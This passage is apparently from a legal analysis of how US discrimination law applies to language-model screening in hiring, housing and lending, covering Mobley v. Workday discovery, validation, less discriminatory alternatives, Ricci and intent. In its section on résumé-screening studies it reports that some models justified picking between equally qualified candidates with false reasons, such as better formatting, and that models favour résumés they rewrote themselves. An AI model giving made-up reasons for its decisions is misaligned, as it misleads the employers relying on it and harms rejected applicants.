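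Appeals courts have applied this differently. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), the Fourth Circuit considered a Virginia trailer park that required adult residents to prove they were in the country legally. The court found it enough that statistics showed the rule was likely to exclude Latino tenants far more often than others. A year later, the Fifth Circuit rejected a challenge to landlords who refused housing vouchers. The plaintiff had not shown that the refusals caused Black people to be the largest group of voucher holders in Dallas.

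Suppose a landlord's language model marks down applicants with thin credit histories. Under the Virginia approach, a rejected applicant would need to show that the model's scores exclude Black applicants more often. Under the Texas approach, the landlord could reply that its model did not cause the racial difference in credit histories. If courts accepted that reply, it would defeat almost every disparate impact claim. Duke Power did not cause the racial difference in high school graduation either, and it still lost *Griggs*. The Virginia approach is more faithful to *Griggs* because the harm at issue is losing the apartment rather than having a thin credit history.

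### What the Mobley plaintiffs could not get

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided what evidence Workday had to hand over. The plaintiffs wanted the bias tests Workday had run on Candidate Skills Match, including the data, code and results. Workday said that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered all of it.

The plaintiffs replied that privilege protects communications, not facts, and that code written by data scientists is an engineering product. Judge Beeler sided with Workday. Maatman and colleagues report that she relied on the company's assurances that its lawyers had curated the data, that the tests were for legal advice rather than business use, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator.

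*The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an analysis by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, describes the precedent the judge found most relevant. In that 2004 case, a federal court in Georgia held that the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. The judge's ruling in the Workday case therefore protects the company's selection and testing of data, but not the applicants' records themselves.

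The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and by sharing test data for another feature, Spotlight, with an outside auditor. Judge Beeler held that merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough. Workday had not argued in court that the results proved its tools fair. If it does, it may have to disclose the data behind those results.

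The second request was for the applicant data of Workday's customers, which would show who applied, how the software rated them and what happened next. A company must produce what is in its possession, custody or control. Workday's standard contract says customers own their content. It lets Workday release a customer's data under a court order, but Judge Beeler held that this did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. She encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

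Judge Lin upheld the privilege ruling on June 24. She also asked for further review of whether Workday possessed the customer data, because the data is stored on Workday's servers. According to Strydom, the court decided in July that Workday did not possess it, because each customer has a separate, password-protected account that Workday's contracts forbid it to enter freely.

The plaintiffs did better on the third request. Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports, which count its own workforce each year by race, ethnicity and sex, and its filings with the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the documents may show whether it knew of possible disparities. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), she reminded the parties that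 even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value". The documents are of limited use, however, because in June Judge Lin struck out the plaintiffs' theory that Workday was also liable as an employer for its own hiring.

Finally, Judge Beeler dismissed as moot a request for applicants' names, since the plaintiffs had told other companies that they did not need them.

The plaintiffs can still subpoena applicant data from the employers, but they have to pursue each employer separately. They received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 and then issued no subpoenas for months. A better-organised plaintiff might have had the data by now, so *Mobley* probably makes the rules themselves look like more of an obstacle than they are.

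The privilege ruling may have the more lasting effect. Under it, a vendor can test its product, learn that it disadvantages Black applicants, and keep the result from the people who were rejected. The argument for the rule is that vendors would test less if every result could end up in court. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to copy Workday's arrangement, which suggests that more tests will become secret. Employers cannot rely on those tests either, as Strydom points out, and will need their own evidence that their screening is fair.

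### The end of workforce reports

The EEOC (2026) has proposed abolishing the kind of report that Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce, the EEO-1, which private employers with at least 100 employees file each year. The proposal, published on July 23, 2026, would also end five similar reports and the related record-keeping rules.

The EEOC's main objection is that the reports make employers classify people by race without any allegation of wrongdoing, which it thinks may be unconstitutional. It also argues that they can encourage employers to discriminate to make their numbers look better, and that any benefit is too small to justify the cost. The public comment period closed on August 24.

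Losing the EEO-1 would do limited damage to a case about a language model. The report counts everyone on the payroll, so a company that employs 5,000 people and hires 200 a year through a biased screener might show almost no change. Two of the other reports, on apprenticeship programmes and unions, do count applicants, but they cover few of the employers likely to use these tools.

The proposal does not change the EEOC's power to demand records, including from vendors, when it investigates a charge. *EEOC Sues For Applicant Testing Results In Hiring Bias Probe* (Cullen, 2026) reports that the agency went to court in May 2026 to obtain records from a provider of candidate screening services. This power is unlikely to help a rejected applicant with a disparate impact complaint, because the EEOC has told its staff to close such charges.

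### Estimating race from names and addresses

Even complete hiring records may not show applicants' race. Employers usually make the question voluntary, and lenders generally may not ask it except for home loans. Analysts can instead estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives.

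Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The address triples the odds that she is Black, from 1:1 to 3:1, so her probability rises from 50% to 75%:

(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

The method makes many mistakes about individuals. In a 2014 study for a lenders' trade group that was then fighting the CFPB's use of the method, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane tested it on mortgage borrowers whose race was known. When they counted only people with at least an 80% probability of being Black, they found fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers. A lower cutoff finds more of them but also produces more false matches. Many analysts use the probabilities as weights instead of setting a cutoff.

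Errors in assigning applicants to groups can weaken a real case. In the example of the 1,000 warehouse applicants, if the method labels a quarter of group B as A and a tenth of group A as B, regardless of who passed, the measured pass rates become 28.6% for A and 22.5% for B. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.79, and z falls from 3.2 to 2.1, close to the point at which a court might attribute the gap to chance.

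Errors can also exaggerate a gap. The method is best at identifying Black people in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If a model gives lower scores to applicants from those neighbourhoods, the Black applicants it scores lowest are also the ones the method identifies most easily, so the estimated gap will be too large.

None of this helps with age or disability, which neither a surname nor an address reveals. Analysts can sometimes estimate age from graduation dates. The *Mobley* plaintiffs have said that they do not need names, so they will have to rely mainly on what applicants told employers about themselves.

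### Records that would make proof possible

An employer that wanted to know whether its screener was discriminating would need a log for every application. The log should include the full prompt, the résumé text as the model received it, the exact model version and settings, the model's original answer, the cutoff, and what a recruiter did next and when. The employer could store applicants' race, sex and age separately, where the model cannot use them, and link them to the results later.

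With that log, an analyst could calculate pass rates for each job and version and then combine them properly. If the model is still available, she could also score the real applicants' résumés again with a different prompt or with career gaps removed and see whether the disparity shrinks. That would be much better evidence of causation than the original pass rates. An employer that ran the model for a month without letting it affect decisions could also compare the model's choices with those of recruiters.

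Federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for a year, and longer once someone files a charge, but do not clearly require them to create logs of prompts and outputs. CDF Labor Law advises employers to save more than application forms and, before signing a vendor contract, to make sure it gives them access to their applicant data, scores and bias tests.

Such records give an applicant evidence to sue with, so an employer might prefer not to keep them. The 1978 guidelines, which the EEOC plans to repeal, discourage this by letting federal agencies infer a disparate impact when an employer has failed to keep the figures.

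## When is a model's unequal effect justified?

An employer can lawfully use a model that rejects one group more often if it proves that the scores relate to the job, and if the applicant cannot then identify a comparable method with a smaller gap. Many employers would struggle to prove that the scores relate to the job. In published tests, the best language models usually pick the stronger of two résumés, but these tests don't show that the people they pick do better work. Applicants may now find it easier to identify a comparable method with a smaller gap, because an employer can try another prompt or cutoff with little effort. It is less clear how far an employer may adjust a model to reduce the gap before the adjustment itself counts as discrimination.

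### What the defendant must prove

Under Title VII, the employer must persuade the court that its practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. On the traditional reading, saving recruiters' time would not be enough, since a program that rejected people at random would also save time. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

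Landlords face a similar test. Under HUD's rule, which the agency has proposed to repeal, a practice with an unequal effect must be necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. A landlord could say that its score predicts unpaid rent, but would need evidence that it does. In credit, the older standard was whether the practice met a legitimate business need. That standard now matters under federal law only if a court restores the effects test that the CFPB removed.

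The federal age act has a lighter defence, that the decision rested on a reasonable factor other than age, which also removes the third step. The Supreme Court said in *Smith v. City of Jackson* that this defence does not depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, so the age collective in *Mobley* cannot defeat the defence by pointing to one.

### Three ways to validate a score

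Employers usually defend a hiring test with a validation study, which checks whether the test measures something the job requires. The 1978 federal guidelines describe three kinds of evidence. The EEOC plans to repeal the guidelines, and OPM, the government's personnel office, has already removed references to them from federal hiring rules. Employers would still have to justify their tests after a repeal, because that burden comes from the statute.

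Criterion validity means that scores predict or track performance on the job. To show it for a language model, an employer would save each new hire's score, measure the person's work a year later and calculate the correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. No hiring method comes close to 1. In a 2022 reanalysis of decades of studies, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience.

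A small employer could not easily run this study. If the correlation were 0.2, the employer would need results for nearly 100 hires before the correlation was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the provider might replace the model before then. If the employer hires only applicants who scored 8 or more, it also never learns how those it rejected, such as applicants who scored 5, would have done.

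An employer also can't always rely on someone else's validation study. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a paper mill's validation study partly because it had tested experienced white workers, while the mill gave the tests to younger and often non-white applicants. The study also relied on supervisors comparing workers by a vague standard. A vendor that validated its screener on software engineers in 2025 would have trouble defending its use, with a different prompt, on warehouse applicants.

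A test has content validity if it is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. A résumé score is rarely a sample of the work. An employer has a better case if the model only checks for a required licence, since the employer can defend the licence requirement itself. The guidelines do not accept content evidence for traits such as leadership or judgment, so an employer whose prompt asks for "leadership potential" needs another kind of proof.

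Construct validity means that the score measures a characteristic, such as numerical reasoning, that matters for success in the job. The employer would have to show both that the characteristic matters and that the model measures it. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, propose a way to do part of this. The researchers, who work at the freelance marketplace Malt, build artificial profiles that combine attributes in every possible way, then estimate how much weight the model gives each one. An employer could use this method to check whether a model prompted to assess "reliability" mostly judges it by an unbroken work history.

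The Office of Legal Counsel objects that these requirements are too demanding. It counts 34 essential documentation requirements for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. The complaint about paperwork is fair, especially for small employers. But a court could accept a simpler study without presuming, as the Office does, that every selection test is job-related.

### Do the scores pick the better candidate?

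Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they wrote a résumé that met the requirements. They then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding one to three preferred qualifications. They asked the models which candidate was stronger and allowed them to decline to choose.

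| Model | Correct when résumés differed by one qualification | Correct when they differed by three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges show how results varied with which of two models wrote the résumés. Most errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm than picking the weaker candidate if a person then reviews the pair. A vendor that forces the model to rank everyone removes this safeguard. On real résumés from an online forum, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on average.

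The models did worse with equally qualified candidates. When the résumés signaled race or gender, most models picked one candidate in more than 10% of the pairs instead of declining to choose. Some justified the choice with false reasons, such as better formatting when the two résumés looked much the same.

These results give an employer's defence only limited support. The test treats everything in the job description as relevant, so a model could score perfectly by enforcing an educational requirement that the work does not need, such as Duke Power's diploma rule. Neither this test nor earlier studies measured job performance. Castleman and colleagues note that the earlier studies compared models with human ratings or past hiring decisions, which may themselves be biased.

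For the same reason, agreement between models is weak evidence. In a study of cover letters, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine models ranked candidates very similarly, with an average correlation above 0.9. Their scores were consistent, but the models could share the same mistakes.

A model can also judge competence fairly well and still react to how an applicant presents it. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measured how well small open models recovered a known order of competence. The best scored 0.781, ahead of simple keyword matching, but models with higher scores did not necessarily keep their decisions when only the presentation changed.

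Lenders can collect better evidence because they eventually learn who repaid. But *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that repayment can take years to observe and that lenders see it only for the people they approved. A lender that rejects most applicants with irregular incomes therefore has little data to prove that those rejections were justified.

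### Models that prefer writing by models

Many applicants now write their résumés with the same kind of software that employers use to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before these tools became common, then asked each model to compare its own version with the original. After controlling for quality, they found that the major models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

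To study what happens when everyone uses AI, Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine of those models score them. The evaluators consistently ranked letters from two small models, which people can run free on a laptop, below the others. Showing the evaluators the CV as well as the letter weakened these preferences, reducing the largest average advantage for any writing model from 0.45 to 0.12. Even with the CV, the choice of writing tool in the worst pairing pushed about two of every 25 strong candidates below weaker ones.

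This preference is not illegal in itself, since no statute protects people who write their own applications. It becomes a legal problem if a protected group uses the favoured tools less. Suppose applicants over 55 more often write their own résumés and score lower as a result. The employer would have to defend a score that partly measures software use, which is irrelevant to a job such as driving a forklift. It would also have trouble calling the preference necessary, because Xu and colleagues reduced it by 17% to 63% by telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

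### Equal accuracy, different people

Two screeners can be equally accurate and still reject different people. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 warehouse applicants from earlier could do the job, 240 in group A and 160 in group B. The employer tries two prompts, and each selects 320 people for interview.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 240 of 600 (40%) | 192 of 600 (32%) |
| Group B selected | 80 of 400 (20%) | 128 of 400 (32%) |
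| Ratio of selection rates | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Capable people selected | 260 | 260 |
| Capable people missed | 140 | 140 |

With either prompt, the model judges 80% of applicants correctly, and the employer interviews the same number of capable people. But with Prompt 1 the model misses 90 of the 160 capable people in group B (56%), while with Prompt 2 it misses 35% of the capable people in each group.

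Different models can often do the same task about equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that this undermines the common assumption that reducing a disparity must make a model less accurate. Their main real-world example is Upstart, a lending company that let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones, then tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted its training settings. It found versions that performed comparably and had a smaller disparity.

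How much a model's disparity can be reduced without losing accuracy depends on how many errors there are to redistribute. A model that was right about 99% of applicants could change few decisions without becoming less accurate. If the groups really differed in qualifications, it would also show a disparity that no equally accurate alternative would remove. Résumé screening is far less accurate than that, so there is probably room to reduce its disparities without making it less accurate.

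### Must the employer look for an alternative?

Black and colleagues propose that companies should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using a model. Developers already compare many versions for accuracy, so also comparing them for disparity adds little work, whereas a rejected applicant usually has neither the model nor the data. It is also hard to call a practice necessary if an equally good one with less disparity was easy to find.

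There is some precedent for making employers consider alternatives. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. In *EEOC v. Dial* (2006), another appeals court still treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. The 1978 guidelines call for a search for alternatives as part of a validity study.

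The text of Title VII is the main obstacle to requiring employers to search for less discriminatory alternatives. In 1991 Congress required applicants to demonstrate an alternative and made employers liable if they "refuse[] to adopt" it, which suggests that an employer must know about the alternative first. HUD considered the same issue for housing in 2013 and left the burden on plaintiffs, because defendants would otherwise have to prove that no alternative existed. A court is therefore unlikely to announce a general duty to search. But an employer that never tried a second prompt will have a harder time proving that it needed the first one.

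A company might also object that a search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues that a company can stop when another attempt would probably reduce the disparity too little to be worthwhile, and offers statistical tools for showing that it searched enough. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a model with less disparity at a given level of performance can be computationally intractable, but argue that this should rarely prevent a useful search in practice.

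Their more serious objection is about proof in court. Someone who already has the data can always construct a rule that looks perfect on it, for example by selecting exactly the right people from the old records and an equal share of each group from the new ones. Such a rule would be useless for the next applicant, so Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts need a standard of reasonableness as well as numbers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a better alternative exists, where an alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups. This rules out closing a gap by judging one group less accurately.

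Courts also disagree about how good the alternative must be. Some require it to be equally effective, while the EEOC has in the past accepted one that is comparably effective. Courts consider cost, but the court in *Lorillard* held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. If a second prompt for a language model halves the disparity but adds an hour a week to recruiters' review, the employer might win if the alternative must be equally effective and lose if it need only be comparably effective.

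### What a deployer can change

Black and colleagues wrote mainly about companies that develop their own models. An employer that licenses a language model usually cannot retrain it, but it can change the prompt, the information the model receives, the cutoff or the provider.

Rewriting the prompt is the cheapest way to reduce a model's unequal effect, but also the least predictable. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" closed the approval gap in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage test, but similar instructions failed in Karvonen and Marks' more realistic hiring prompts. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested four small models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers. Telling the models that identical candidates should receive identical scores reduced the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups only from 0.067 to 0.061.

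An employer that tries many prompts can also mistake random error for a smaller gap. Suppose ten prompts all have a true gap of five percentage points, and random error in each test is typically about three points. The smallest of the ten measured gaps would average about 0.4 points, so the employer would think it had nearly solved the problem. It should test the winning prompt again on applicants it did not use in the search.

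Changing the inputs can remove a cause of the disparity. The employer could drop cover letters, or hide graduation dates and the reasons for career gaps. It could also copy the Upstart monitor's approach and test different combinations of inputs. A résumé with five sections has only 31 possible combinations, which a computer could test in an afternoon. The employer would lose some information by removing inputs, so it would need to check accuracy as well as the disparity.

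Moving the cutoff changes how many people the employer interviews. A lower cutoff takes more recruiter time. It often brings the groups' pass rates closer together, but it can also move them further apart. In Gaebler and colleagues' Texas data, moving the cutoff by one point reversed which groups passed more often.

Switching providers can help one group and hurt another. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that the 29 models it tested tended to favour women and Black candidates and to penalise disabled ones. Alignment, the later training that providers use to shape a model's behaviour, moved the effect of disability in the opposite direction from the effects of race and gender. Rankings of providers also depend on the task. Pagan and colleagues tested nine models as evaluators of job applications. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive to which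 tool had written a cover letter when given only the letter, but the least sensitive when also given the CV.

### When a correction becomes discrimination

*Ricci v. DeStefano* is the main warning to employers that want to correct a model for its racial results. New Haven threw out the results of firefighters' exams after 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates for lieutenant passed. The Supreme Court agreed that a gap of this kind could start a disparate impact case, but found that the city had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

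One proposed alternative was to give the oral exam more weight than the written one. The Court said that changing the weights could well have violated a separate provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. That provision forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

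This ban rules out the most obvious fix for a biased model. Suppose an audit shows that a screener takes half a point off every résumé with a Black-sounding name. Adding half a point to Black applicants' scores would cancel the error exactly, but it would adjust scores by race. The employer would instead have to remove names from the résumés or make the model ignore them.

If an employer instead chooses between Prompt 1 and Prompt 2 before using either, every applicant faces the same instructions and cutoff, and it alters nobody's score. *Ricci* leaves employers free to plan a fair test before they give it. The firefighters in that case had also spent months preparing for an exam whose rules the city had announced, but applicants do not study for a particular prompt and have no claim to the one that would have favoured them.

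The opposing argument is that the employer picked Prompt 2 because of its racial results. Under Prompt 2, 48 fewer people in group A get interviews, and some of those rejected could show that they would have passed under Prompt 1. The Office of Legal Counsel would call that choice intentional discrimination, even though the prompt never mentions race. The Supreme Court has not decided the point. In 2024 it declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's neutral admissions policy, over a dissent by Justice Alito, and the Montgomery County case now before it raises related questions.

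As the law stands, the employer has the better argument if it tests prompts on past applications, keeps accuracy at least as high and applies the new version only to future applicants. It is at greater risk if it scores this month's applicants, dislikes the racial mix and scores them again, which looks much like what New Haven did. Employers that hire all year will find it harder to tell these cases apart, since every change follows some results. Ignoring the gap is also risky. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the Office's opinion a danger to the employers who rely on it.

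Corrections for age and disability are legally safer. The ban on adjusting scores covers neither trait. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal age act does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones, and the ADA does not let people sue for discrimination based on their lack of a disability. An employer that found its model marking down career gaps caused by illness could tell the model to disregard them with little risk of a *Ricci* claim.

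## Can there be intentional discrimination when no person intended it?

An employer may face a claim of intentional discrimination whether it adjusts a model because of its racial results or uses the model unchanged. If a person writes a protected trait, or a deliberate proxy for one, into screening software, the case is ordinary disparate treatment. The law is unsettled when an applicant's name affects a model's output and nobody knew that it would. Supreme Court precedent probably favours the employer, although the Court's test of causation gives applicants a serious argument. An employer that learns of the effect and keeps using the model is in a much weaker position.

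The question matters more now that federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* (2026) limits the agency's lending discrimination cases to those with a discriminatory intent or motive, though staff may still examine whether a neutral policy hides such a motive. A lender whose model marks down Black applicants without anyone's knowledge would fall outside that limit. Intent also matters under Title VII, where proving it lets plaintiffs recover distress and punitive damages, up to a combined $300,000 from the largest employers.

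### What a plaintiff has to prove

Title VII forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, sex or another listed trait. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which extended the ban on sex discrimination to gay and transgender workers, the Supreme Court said that a court applying those words should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps an otherwise identical woman who is attracted to men, sex is a but-for cause of the firing, even if the employer also had other reasons.

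The Court also said that in a disparate treatment case the difference in treatment must be intentional. The employers in *Bostock* had deliberately fired people for being gay or transgender, so the Court did not have to decide whether causation would be enough without intent.

Title VII offers a second route, added in 1991. A plaintiff can show that the trait was a "motivating factor" even if other factors contributed. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the plaintiff can get a court order and lawyers' fees but no damages. The ADEA has no such provision, so an older applicant must prove that age was a but-for cause.

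Direct evidence of intent, such as an email saying "no one over 50", is rare. Most plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence and follow the steps set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The applicant shows that she was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that it kept looking for someone else. The employer then gives a lawful reason for rejecting her, and she tries to show that this reason is a pretext, or cover, for discrimination.

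### When a person writes the rule

iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China, is the simplest example. According to the EEOC, the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and it turned away more than 200 people. The company denied the allegations and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

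Norton Rose Fulbright's *US EEOC's first settlement in AI hiring discrimination* treats this as an AI case, but Seyfarth, another law firm, points out that the complaint described only a rule applied to dates of birth. The case required no new legal theory, because a manager who rejected the same applications by hand would have broken the same law. The result would be the same if someone put the two age limits in a language model's prompt.

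The company held the evidence of the rule, but one applicant exposed it. The software rejected her immediately. About a day later she applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview, HR Dive reported. This was a counterfactual audit with a single pair of applications. The same test would prove less against a language model whose answers vary from one run to the next.

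### When the prompt uses a stand-in

Few employers will type an age limit into a prompt, but some may ask for a "recent graduate" or a "digital native". Under the EEOC's long-standing regulations, job advertisements asking for a "recent college graduate" generally violate the ADEA. The regulation doesn't apply directly to prompts, because they aren't advertisements, but such a phrase in a prompt would be useful evidence of what the employer wanted.

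In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court considered a company that had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension rights took effect. The Court held that years of service and age are different things, so firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not automatically age discrimination. It would be age discrimination if the employer used length of service as a stand-in for age, assuming that long-serving workers were old. An employer that asks a model for recent graduates because it pays entry-level wages therefore has a defence, but not if it asks for them because it wants young people. The CFPB's 2026 rule makes a similar distinction in lending.

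"Culture fit" is a harder phrase to judge. A manager may mean that the person should work well in a team, while the model may favour applicants whose hobbies and schools resemble those it associates with a typical office. The manager then has no discriminatory purpose, even though the phrase caused the harm. To show a purpose, the applicant would need earlier drafts of the prompt, messages about why someone chose the phrase, or evidence that the employer departed from its normal procedure, all of which the employer or its vendor holds. A written prompt still helps applicants, because a human interviewer's idea of a good fit may leave no record.

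### The grants cancelled with ChatGPT

The most detailed ruling on responsibility for a language model's output concerns federal grants. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She also held that the officials from the cost-cutting office DOGE who chose which grants to cancel had no legal authority to do so.

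Staff at the endowment had already rated grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). A DOGE official, Justin Fox, then looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had not linked to DEI. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT understood the term, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

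ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature.

The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. Judge McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had chosen ChatGPT, written the prompt and set the criterion, and Fox had copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Fox had also testified that he agreed with particular answers, including one about a documentary on a massacre of Black people. He called the documentary DEI because it focused on a single race.

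The equal protection ruling is closer to employment law than the free speech question that took up most of the argument over ChatGPT. Fox had searched the grants for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and he did nothing to stop ChatGPT from relying on race. The judge held that a model's classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when the government adopts them in its official decisions.

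The law firm Sidley warns that similar issues could arise when a company uses any language model. It is probably right about responsibility for the output, because an employer that selects a model, writes the prompt and follows the scores has done what Fox did and would have as much trouble blaming the software. The comparison is weaker if a vendor wrote the prompt and kept it secret.

The ruling gives job applicants less help in proving intent. Fox's question targeted a viewpoint, many of the answers explicitly mentioned race or sex, and he endorsed such answers under oath. An employer that asks a model to find good forklift drivers has done none of this. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee also does not bind private employers.

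The case also shows how much proof depends on access to records. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the judge ordered it to search properly, it handed over about 3,700 more. A rejected applicant would probably never see the employer's prompt without a similar order.

### When the score changes with the name

Suppose a model gives the same résumé a 7 under the name Emily and a 6 under the name Lakisha, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7. The prompt did not mention race, and the employer did not know that names affected the scores.

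The argument for liability is that someone changed one thing and the outcome changed, which meets the *Bostock* test exactly. The law professor Katie Eyer argues in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* (2021) that courts should treat this test as the core of disparate treatment, instead of searching for a bad state of mind.

Older cases give the argument some support. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women on average live longer. The Supreme Court found this illegal, although the statistics were accurate and the employer had no ill will toward women. A model that has learned to associate names with job performance also treats an individual according to a group pattern.

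In *Bostock*, the Court imagined a job application form with a single box for applicants who are Black or Catholic, and an employer that rejects everyone who ticks it without learning which they are. That employer would still break the law. By the same reasoning, an employer should not escape liability merely because it never looked at the names.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that if liability depends on intent, companies could avoid it by handing decisions to software that has none. They propose either treating the software as if it had intentions or holding the companies that design and use it to objective standards of conduct.

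The reply is that every employer in these examples chose the rule. Someone at the Los Angeles department decided to charge women more, and someone designed the imaginary form. In *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), a disability case, the Supreme Court said that a manager who truly did not know about an applicant's disability could not have rejected him because of it. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), the Court described Title VII's ban on disparate treatment as a ban on certain motives. A language model has no motive in the legal sense, and its user in this example had no discriminatory motive.

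Applicants might compare the model to a biased supervisor who persuades an unbiased boss to fire someone. The Supreme Court allowed liability of that kind in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), but only if the supervisor acted out of bias and intended the harm. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, 2016), which studied earlier screening software, found that disparate treatment law does little about discrimination that nobody intended, and that disparate impact is the better fit.

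In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the test itself, arguing that race is not a single feature that an experimenter can switch while holding the rest of a person's life constant. Her criticism of name audits is fair, but it is unlikely to defeat a claim in court because *Bostock* requires judges to make much the same comparison.

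Under current law the employer has the better case, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly linked disparate treatment to motive. The applicants' argument is still strong enough that a court could accept it, particularly if the court reads "because of" literally and notes that Title VII's main hiring provision never uses the word "intentional". No appeals court appears to have decided the question in a case involving a language model.

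### Proving that race changed one person's result

Even a court that accepted causation without intent would need proof about the particular applicant. Suppose again that a model shortlists 56% of applicants with white names and 54% of otherwise identical applicants with Black names. It would reject 460 out of 1,000 Black applicants, and about 440 if the same people had white names. If a white name never hurts an applicant's chances, race made the difference for about 20 of the 460, or 4%. The audit proves that the model reacts to race, but any one of the 460 would probably have been rejected anyway.

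She would do better to test her own résumé. If the employer's system advanced it 85 times out of 100 under a white-sounding name and only 10 times under hers, she would have strong evidence that race caused her rejection. To run that test, she would need the original prompt, settings and model version, which she would have to get from the employer, the vendor and the model provider.

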